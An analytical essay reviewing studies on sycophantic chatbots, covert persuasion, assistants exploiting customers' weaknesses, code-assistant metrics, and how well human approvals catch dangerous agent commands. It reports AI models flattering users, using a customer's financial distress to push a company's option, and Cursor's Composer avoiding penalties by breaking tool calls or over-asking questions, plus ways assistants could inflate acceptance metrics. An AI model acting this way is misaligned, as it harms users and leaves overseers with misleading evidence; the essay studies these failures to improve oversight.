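In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that came closer than the GPT-4o update to a controlled test of whether users prefer flattery to a good alternative. To measure how common sycophancy is, they first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these writers were, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The study did not compare models before and after training on user approval, so the figure cannot show whether such training is the cause.

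A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as justified or as unjustified. People rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality when the model treated their actions as justified. They also trusted that version more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 per cent higher. After eight exchanges with it, they felt more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

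This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that condemned the user. It is also hard to say how many people the flattery misled, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and no outsider judged who was at fault. The other two experiments provide better evidence of distorted judgement. In those, participants imagined themselves as someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and those who read a flattering reply felt 1.6 to 2.1 points more in the right.

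*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a fairer alternative, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering one, compared with 33 per cent in an even split. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

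People still preferred flattery in the fairer comparison, but the harm to their judgement is less certain. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. The two teams measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other, but some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the condemning chatbot.

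### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Most discussed personal matters every other day with one of the three chatbots, and a control group used none. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. This is evidence of harm, but the effect is small and self-reported.

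The experiment also helps to test Oberman's assumptions. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, yet people felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. This supports the objection that clearing an assistant's memory does not undo the effects of earlier conversations on the user.

Users rated the flattering chatbot's conversations as more helpful than the neutral one's, but those ratings did not rise over the three weeks. This suggests that flattery raises approval immediately, rather than gradually as users come to rely on the chatbot. If so, shorter sessions would not remove an assistant's incentive to flatter.

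### How users rate harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to identify conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In some, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send word for word.

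Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development. Harm of this kind therefore looks uncommon for an assistant that only writes code, although the classifier did not check for faulty programs.

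Risky conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average, including those in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. But ratings were far below average when a user appeared to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message the assistant wrote, which they later regretted. Users probably gave lower ratings when they had noticed the harm.

The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so the ratings are consistent with an incentive but don't prove one.

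Companies often don't train directly on raw ratings and may instead use a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among its choices hardly changed as the sets grew, so the model did little to reward or discourage them on these prompts.

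### Newer models and customers' weaknesses

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model from 2024. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, some much more recent, as a company's website assistant. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. They also varied one sentence in the customer's message, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue.

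Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for it. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With the goal, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Across the nine open models, the goal made arguments based on the customer's situation more common, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who said money was no issue. The corresponding figure for anxious customers was 6.7 points.

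The goal came from written instructions, so these results don't show that training on approval would teach current models to do this. They do show that most of the models can already adapt an argument to a weakness a user reveals. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, so not every recent model follows such an instruction. The researchers wrote the customers' messages themselves, and the study did not measure effects on people.

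### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Language models can change people's minds in conversations about a subject researchers have chosen. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

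Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search and voice, and had people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

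The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

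One reason is that basic income seldom came up. In the covert group, 40 per cent of people never saw it mentioned, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments therefore had little effect even on the people who saw them. The chatbot made them only in passing, and people had on average two or three conversations that included one.

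This is good evidence that a chatbot in everyday use does not easily change people's political opinions without their noticing. It is less reassuring about an assistant trained on user acceptance, because this chatbot's instructions were fixed and it could not learn from what worked. It also argued against what people already believed, whereas a flattering assistant agrees with them.

When an assistant asks a user to approve a change, the conversation is always about the merits of that change, so the assistant also doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez and colleagues tested a similar situation before their main experiment by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, a hidden instruction made the chatbot present social media more favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign,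 and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later.

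## Choosing what to count in a code assistant

Chatbot developers often have little evidence of acceptance beyond a thumbs-up, but a code editor can log every suggestion, the key press that accepted it and each later edit to the same lines. The project's version history also records who merged the code and who repaired it. Teams that build code assistants can therefore choose between several measures of acceptance. Each measure can rise without any benefit to the user, but for different reasons, which leave different evidence in the logs.

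### What the 2022 Copilot study found

Acceptance rate is a respected measure largely because of a study by GitHub staff. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) asked users of the Copilot preview how productive the tool made them and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. Users accepted 27 per cent of the suggestions they saw. To the researchers' surprise, this rate predicted reported productivity better than any measure of whether the accepted code lasted. Its correlation with reported productivity was 0.24, compared with zero for the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes.

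Programmers change a lot of what they accept. The average user accepted 504 suggestions in the four weeks. Ten minutes after being accepted, 241 were unchanged and 382 were at least mostly intact. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that programmers may value suggestions as templates to rework, which would explain why people who rewrote a lot did not feel less productive.

The link is weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between users (0.24² ≈ 0.058). The study also compares different people at one time, and someone who likes Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly. It therefore does not show that raising a person's acceptance rate would make that person more productive. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a developer who accidentally accepts 80 per cent of suggestions because of a faulty Tab key.

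The survey also measured how productive people felt, and those impressions can be wrong. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with early-2025 tools in which experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but people's impressions of their own speed may still be unreliable.

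Acceptance also varied when the model stayed the same. Users in the United States accepted 21.2 per cent of suggestions during working hours and 23.5 per cent at weekends. Under a promotion rule with a fixed threshold, an assistant would qualify more easily if its record came from weekend projects. Ziegler and colleagues recommend using acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, but not as the only measure of quality. They consider it less valid when how the tool works changes substantially.

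Splitting suggestions inflates the acceptance rate. If users accept 27 out of 100 suggestions, the rate is 27 per cent. If each suggestion is instead shown in two halves, and only users who accept the first half see the second, and they always accept it, the count becomes 54 acceptances out of 127, or 43 per cent.

### Six measures and their weak points

| Measure | What it counts | What improves it without helping the user | Trace in the logs |
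|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions, out of those shown | Withholding hard suggestions, or cutting them into pieces | Fewer suggestions per opportunity, or fewer characters per acceptance |
| Strong acceptance | Accepted suggestions that the user neither deletes nor largely rewrites, out of those shown | Padding suggestions with lines nobody bothers to edit | Longer suggestions, with as many edited lines as before |
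| Share of code completed | Characters the assistant inserts, out of all characters written | Wordy code | More characters per finished task |
| Retention | Accepted output still in place after a set time | Working in files that rarely change, or for users who never look at the code again | High retention only in quiet files, or in files nobody has opened since |
| Revert rate | Merged changes that someone later undoes | Repairing faults with ordinary edits instead of undoing the change | Bug fixes to the same lines soon after merging |
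| Merge rate | Proposed sets of changes that enter the project, out of those opened | Merging without review, or proposing only trivial changes | No independent reviewer, or smaller changes |

The strong acceptance measure comes from a study of Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant for writing scripts that configure computer systems. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,910 returning users, who accepted 65.9 per cent of 62,099 suggestions. The rate fell to 49.1 per cent under strong acceptance, which excludes suggestions that users accepted but then deleted, suggestions whose content they changed by at least half, and suggestions in which they replaced the module, the component that determines what the script does.

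Deletions made up most of the difference. Users deleted 18 per cent of the suggestions they had accepted. They may have pressed Tab to inspect these suggestions rather than to approve them, because the grey preview text was hard to read and accepting a suggestion was the easiest way to see it clearly.

The stricter measure makes mistakes too. In 346 of the 1,710 accepted suggestions where the user edited the module name, the user only shortened the full name to an equivalent short form. Strong acceptance counts these as rejections even though the assistant had chosen the right module. An assistant could also exploit the 50 per cent limit. A six-line suggestion fails if the user rewrites four of its lines, but it passes if the assistant adds four lines of comments that the user leaves alone, because the user has then edited only 40 per cent of it.

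De Moor and colleagues use the share of code completed by the assistant as their main measure at JetBrains, a maker of code editors. This share is harder to raise by withholding suggestions, but an assistant can raise it by writing longer code. If a programmer types 600 characters and the assistant inserts 400, the share is 40 per cent. If the assistant takes 800 characters to do the same job, the share rises to 57 per cent. Comparing the total length of code for similar tasks would reveal this.

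### Cursor Tab and the cost of an interruption

Cursor's simplified reward for Tab gives 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. Three rejections cancel out one acceptance, so the expected reward is positive only when a suggestion has more than a 25 per cent chance of being accepted. A team can set any other threshold, T, by giving 1 − T for an acceptance and −T for a rejection. The 2022 version of Copilot had a separate filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15 per cent, which corresponds to allowing between five and six rejections for every acceptance.

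A single threshold treats all suggestions as equally valuable. It would hide a 30-line function with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance and show a closing bracket with a 90 per cent chance, even though the function might save far more work. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of moving to another part of the code. This reduces the bias towards trivial suggestions, but a team that rewards size should check that suggestions don't become longer than necessary.

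The new Tab model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate is 28 per cent higher. If both figures describe the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions is almost unchanged. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303. The number they did not accept would fall from 700 to about 487.

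A perfect filter could have produced almost the same result without improving any suggestions. Hiding 210 suggestions that users would have rejected leaves 300 acceptances out of 790, which raises the rate by 27 per cent. Real filters also remove some suggestions that users would have accepted, about 5 per cent of those removed in one Copilot experiment that de Moor and colleagues cite. At that error rate, Cursor would have lost about 10 acceptances and needed about 14 more from better suggestions to reach 303.

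Whether this is gaming depends on which suggestions disappeared. Seeing 30 per cent fewer unwanted suggestions while accepting roughly as many helps someone trying to concentrate, and Cursor says it wanted fewer distractions. But the number of acceptances would also stay the same if the model replaced some long, useful suggestions with short, obvious ones. The amount of code users accepted would settle the matter, but Cursor's announcement doesn't include it.

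JetBrains did measure this when it tested two ways of showing fewer suggestions. Its filter hides suggestions after the model has generated them, and its trigger controls whether the model generates one at all. In the table, a cancellation is an explicit dismissal, such as pressing Escape.

| Test | Users | Acceptance rate | Cancellation rate | Share of code completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
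| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

\* Not statistically significant

In every test, the acceptance rate rose while the assistant wrote a smaller share of the code. The filter tests were too small to establish the drop in the assistant's share, but the much larger trigger test did establish it. Users in the trigger test had fewer suggestions to dismiss and wrote slightly more of the code themselves. Some programmers would welcome that exchange, but the acceptance rate reflects only the drop in dismissals, not the extra writing.

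The trigger test also casts doubt on the assumption that traffic stays the same. JetBrains set the trigger to block about 20 per cent of requests, yet generated suggestions per user fell by only 13.8 per cent. Users changed how they worked when they saw fewer suggestions, which created more opportunities for suggestions. If Cursor measured its two percentages per opportunity, multiplying them gives a rough estimate at best, since the number of opportunities may also have changed.

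A log of shown suggestions contains no data on what users would have done with hidden ones, so JetBrains has to switch off its existing filter to collect unbiased data for training a new one. It would be less disruptive to show a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would normally hide. If users accept few of them, or only short ones, the filter is removing noise. If they accept long, difficult ones, the acceptance rate is rising partly because the filter withholds useful suggestions.

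### Composer and the argument from real users

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on how users respond, and can release a new version about every five hours. (SpaceX, which bought Cursor, had renamed it Grok Build by December 2026, according to DevOps.com.) Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, agent edits persisted in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response time fell by 10.3 per cent.

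These are modest improvements in measures that go beyond acceptance. But Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the margin of error or how long an edit had to last. Faster replies may also have made users less dissatisfied. If the training reward draws on the same responses as the test, the test is not an independent check. OpenAI's test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update had the same problem.

Composer's two exploits, broken tool calls and clarifying questions, both let the model avoid a penalty. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. An attempt that succeeds with probability q then has an expected reward of 2q − 1, which is negative if q is below one half. Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, so breaking a call earned 0 and was the better option on a task that would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

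The model could also avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too many. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

In both cases the model did what Tab is designed to do when it shows no suggestion and receives zero reward. Showing nothing is fine for an autocomplete tool because the programmer just keeps typing. But if someone asks an agent to fix a program and it avoids the task, the program is still broken. A designer should therefore list every way an agent can end a turn without risking a penalty, and track how often it uses each one.

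Cursor argues that real users are hard to fool for long, and there is some truth to this. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a real user who gets a question instead of an edit can complain, and one whose program crashes often pastes the error message into the next request.

But users' objections help only if they affect the reward. Users who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the developers had discarded those examples. In the other case, Cursor says it caught the fall in editing through monitoring. Monitoring also helps when the users are simulated. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, where the developers noticed that the model had begun leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using none of its tools except the terminal. They added rewards to correct such habits as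 they appeared. Real users may supply additional warnings, but developers still have to watch what the model does in both settings.

Users also can't object to faults they haven't noticed. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, although they had ten minutes to check each one. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for failures that appear immediately, such as a crash, and weak for a security hole or a mistake in code that runs once a month.

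Cursor has a slower measure, Keep Rate, for comparing versions of the software around its models. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define it as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to check each user's reply for signs of satisfaction, and it treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job. Users who have stopped checking the agent's work also move on, so this measure cannot distinguish them from users who checked it and were satisfied.

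### How long agent-written code lasts

Keep Rate and other retention measures are based on the assumption that good code stays in place. Several studies from 2026 test how well this assumption holds over months, using pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone must merge before they become part of a project.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked the lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Within the same project, agents' code did not change sooner than people's code. An agent's line was 17 per cent less likely to change at any given time when each pull request counted equally, but the difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally.

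To show why the weighting matters, the researchers imagine 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody ever touches. In this example, 91 per cent of the lines changed, but only 1 per cent of the pull requests did. Both figures are correct, so a team that chooses between them after seeing the data can report whichever retention rate it prefers.

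In a second paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined this flexibility more systematically by running 88 analyses that varied how they tracked lines, what they counted as a change and how they calculated uncertainty. Code from agents that people supervise closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that code from Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer, changed sooner than human code. Only 3 found this when they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together.

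Retention also depends heavily on where the code goes. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether an agent's code would change than the code itself was (0.78 against 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An assistant that works mainly in files that rarely change will therefore have high retention even if its work is mediocre. A fair test would compare its code with human changes to similar files over the same period.

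People also change good code, for example to add a feature, so counting only changes that fix faults would be more informative. Studies disagree on how agents' code compares with people's by this measure. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' code changed about as often as people's overall, but needed corrective work at a 46 per cent higher rate. *Will It Survive?* found only a small difference in the reasons for changes, with bug fixes making up 35.6 per cent of the changes to agents' code and 32.5 per cent of those to people's.

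Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide what counts as a fix. They measure how well a classifier agrees with human labels using a score called kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the *Revisiting* paper, simple keyword rules scored 0.38, while language models scored about 0.7, close to the agreement between two people. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and scored 0.94 on 100 changes that one of them had labelled. But when Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result on corrective work depended on the classifier. It is still unclear whether agents' code needs more repairs, and a team that counts bug fixes should check its classifier against a sample that people have labelled.

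### Reverts and silent repairs

A revert, which undoes a merged change, looks like a clearer sign of failure than an ordinary edit. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared revert rates within 90 days of merging for code from December 2024 to July 2025. The rate was 11.5 per cent for people, 6.1 per cent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 per cent for Devin. The three other agents in the study did not differ significantly from people.

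These differences are large, but the measure is crude. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had altered most and flagged later changes to that file whose commit messages described a revert. A revert of somebody else's change to the same file could therefore count against the agent, which would penalise agents that work in files that change often. The method also misses faulty code that a developer rewrites under an ordinary commit message, as Kraishan acknowledges.

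A low revert rate can also mean that nobody is checking the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests from agents. Of the 167 from Codex, only one showed a reviewer adding changes, and none showed the agent revising its work after feedback. Codex may produce code that needs little correction, or developers may give it easy tasks or correct its work before opening the pull request. Its users may also just check less. To tell these explanations apart, a team would need an independent review of a random sample of the merged code.

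### Merges that nobody reviewed

Merge rates have the same weakness as acceptance rates, because a merge counts as approval even if no reviewer has read the code. How often this happens depends on what counts as a review.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in the average project, 34.5 per cent of agents' merged pull requests had no human review, compared with 30.5 per cent of people's. That gap is small, but reviews of agents' work were also less independent and involved less discussion between people.

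Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a set of statistics on how developers use these tools, counts only human reviewers other than the pull request's author. By this stricter definition, 44.3 per cent of 230 merged pull requests from agents in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer, rising to 54.5 per cent of 268 in July and August. The share with a human reviewer rose from 33.3 to 44.4 per cent for Claude Code and fell from 87.5 to 70.7 per cent for Cursor. The total therefore depends on which agents are in the sample, and the overall rise in unreviewed pull requests may not mean that individual teams became less careful.

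Merge records are even harder to interpret. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter merged 77.5 per cent of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6 per cent of people's, but a submitter may have read the code carefully before opening the request. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 54 merges by a bot, and in 33 of them a person had already finished a review. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set the bot to merge anything that passed its automated tests. In such cases the log shows which account performed the merge, but not who decided to merge.

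Headlines can confuse the share of changes accepted without review with the share of developers who skip review. The headline in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that developers accept almost half of AI changes without manual review. The text below it describes a rise, within a month, from 10 to around 40 per cent of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step. Those developers could account for far more or far less than 40 per cent of changes, depending on how much code each one produces.

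Unreviewed merging makes the count less accurate, and it is also associated with more maintenance. Xia and Miller found that maintenance of agents' code was about 6 per cent higher for each 10-point rise in the percentage of changes a project merged without review. If that relationship holds across the range, a project that merges 50 per cent of changes without review would have about 19 per cent more maintenance than one that merges 20 per cent that way (1.06³ ≈ 1.19). This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. Still, it suggests that merge rates are least trustworthy in the projects where giving an assistant more authority would do the most damage.

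A higher merge rate isn't always better, even with careful reviewers. In Cursor's June 2026 data on cloud agents, about a third of conversations with a single user message led to a pull request, and developers merged 67 per cent of those. With 12 or more messages, over four in five conversations led to a pull request, and developers merged 59 per cent. That is about 22 merged pull requests per 100 short conversations and at least 47 per 100 long ones. The two groups probably involved different tasks, so the figures don't prove that longer conversations help. But a team that rewarded merge rate alone would steer its agent towards the short conversations, which produced less than half as many merged pull requests.

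### How many changes a team needs to observe

Retention could in principle distinguish a better assistant from a less careful user, which an acceptance log cannot do. In the earlier example, both cases produce 950 accepted proposals out of 1,000, but the careless user's 950 include 50 faulty ones.

Suppose that people change 30 per cent of sound code within five months for ordinary reasons, which is in the range that *Will It Survive?* measured, and change 80 per cent of faulty code. Out of 950 proposals each, the better assistant then has 285 changed and the careless user's assistant has 310, so their retention rates are 70 per cent and 67.4 per cent. A team would need about 4,900 accepted proposals in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small.

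Counting only bug fixes makes the difference easier to detect. If a third of the ordinary changes to sound code and all the changes to faulty code are fixes, people fix 95 proposals (10 per cent) in one case and 130 (13.7 per cent) in the other. About 1,200 proposals in each group would be enough to detect that difference, provided that the team can tell fixes from other changes and somebody finds the faults within five months.

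A large company can collect that many proposals quickly, though it still has to wait for the faults to surface. For a single user with 1,000 proposals, the evidence would arrive months late and still be too weak to justify a promotion. In that case, a team would learn more by testing directly whether the user notices faulty proposals.

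## Testing whether human approvals carry information

An approval is evidence that a proposal is good only if the user would have refused a bad one. A user who approves everything gives a good assistant and a dangerous one the same perfect record. A team can test whether a user would refuse a bad proposal by planting one among the real ones, blocking it from taking effect, and seeing whether the user catches it. Most available evidence is less direct and comes from records of how people supervise agents.

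### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published usage data from Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

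Users may give an agent more freedom out of habit. After hundreds of harmless approval requests, they may stop reading them, turn them off and step in only when something visibly goes wrong. Anthropic leans towards a more favourable explanation, that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene where it matters. Some of the extra freedom does seem justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

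The interruptions don't settle the question. Someone who approves actions one by one has little need to interrupt, so the rate would rise when people switch approvals off even if they paid no more attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are paying some attention, but they might still miss a dangerous command that runs quickly and produces no error.

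The users who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, avoided this problem by comparing earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people, all of whom repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

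Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval rates better than earned trust does, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers also have less to comment on when they find fewer faults. The agents received updates during the study, which did not measure code quality, so better code could explain much of the pattern.

### 97 per cent of prompts, 61 per cent of plans

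Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. A permission prompt covers one action, such as running a command, while a plan, written before the agent starts, describes what it intends to do.

The gap shows that users are willing to refuse the agent. It doesn't show that they approve commands carelessly, because most commands are routine and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. If 1 command in 100 is bad, a user who refuses 3 in 100 is refusing some good commands and may still be approving the bad ones.

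The 97 per cent figure also excludes commands that users have exempted from prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. A promotion rule that counts such actions as approvals would credit the assistant for actions that users were never asked to approve.

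A user who reads every approval prompt may still not learn enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

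### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic also ran a planted test with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing dangerous.

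Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that can review actions in the user's place blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, regardless of session length.

With this many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. A more serious doubt is that the result may not carry over to ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the result while making the automated check the default for many users, so it was arguing for its own product. It also does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocks more commands of every kind will catch more of the dangerous ones too.

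Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result fits both a group in which one person in seven always catches such commands and a group in which everyone catches one in seven. A team that wants to give an assistant more authority based on one user's approvals needs to know which is closer to the truth. The drop after 50 prompts is also hard to interpret, because it's unclear from the announcement whether the planted command was placed at random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

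People probably take more care with their own code, but they would have to do several times better for their approval to be a strong safeguard. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

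The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the check's, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

### When people refuse more

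Reviewers did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people with no software background approved or denied each of the 18 actions in a personal assistant's day. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions and 40.3 per cent of the others. Their answers depended heavily on the action, with 88 per cent allowing an unrequested call to the airport but only 21 per cent allowing a public post saying that the user was travelling.

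Several differences could explain why these people refused so much more often than the paid testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was short. More than a third of the actions were worth refusing, so participants were regularly reminded to check. Overstepping a request is also a different fault from running a dangerous command.

Fatigue is another possible explanation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that routine prompts use up the attention people need for dangerous ones, so a system that asks about fewer actions can catch more of the bad ones. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits this argument. But Yan also tested two designs that showed people an average of 10 or 11 prompts instead of 18, and these groups approved a larger share of the overstepping actions they were asked about (46.1 and 66.8 per cent). Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire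 anyone, and people in the second group saw only the actions that their own rules had referred back to them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts alone will make people more careful.

### From 1 per cent to 0.89 per cent

Suppose that 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and that a user approves 97 per cent of harmless commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 commands, the user approves 9,603 of the 9,900 harmless ones and about 86 of the 100 dangerous ones. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is 86.4 / (86.4 + 9,603), or 0.89 per cent, which is about a tenth lower than the 1 per cent risk before approval.

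| Reviewer | Harmless actions approved | Bad actions approved | Risk after approval, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 97%* | 86.4% | 0.89% |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | 97%* | 95% | 0.98% |
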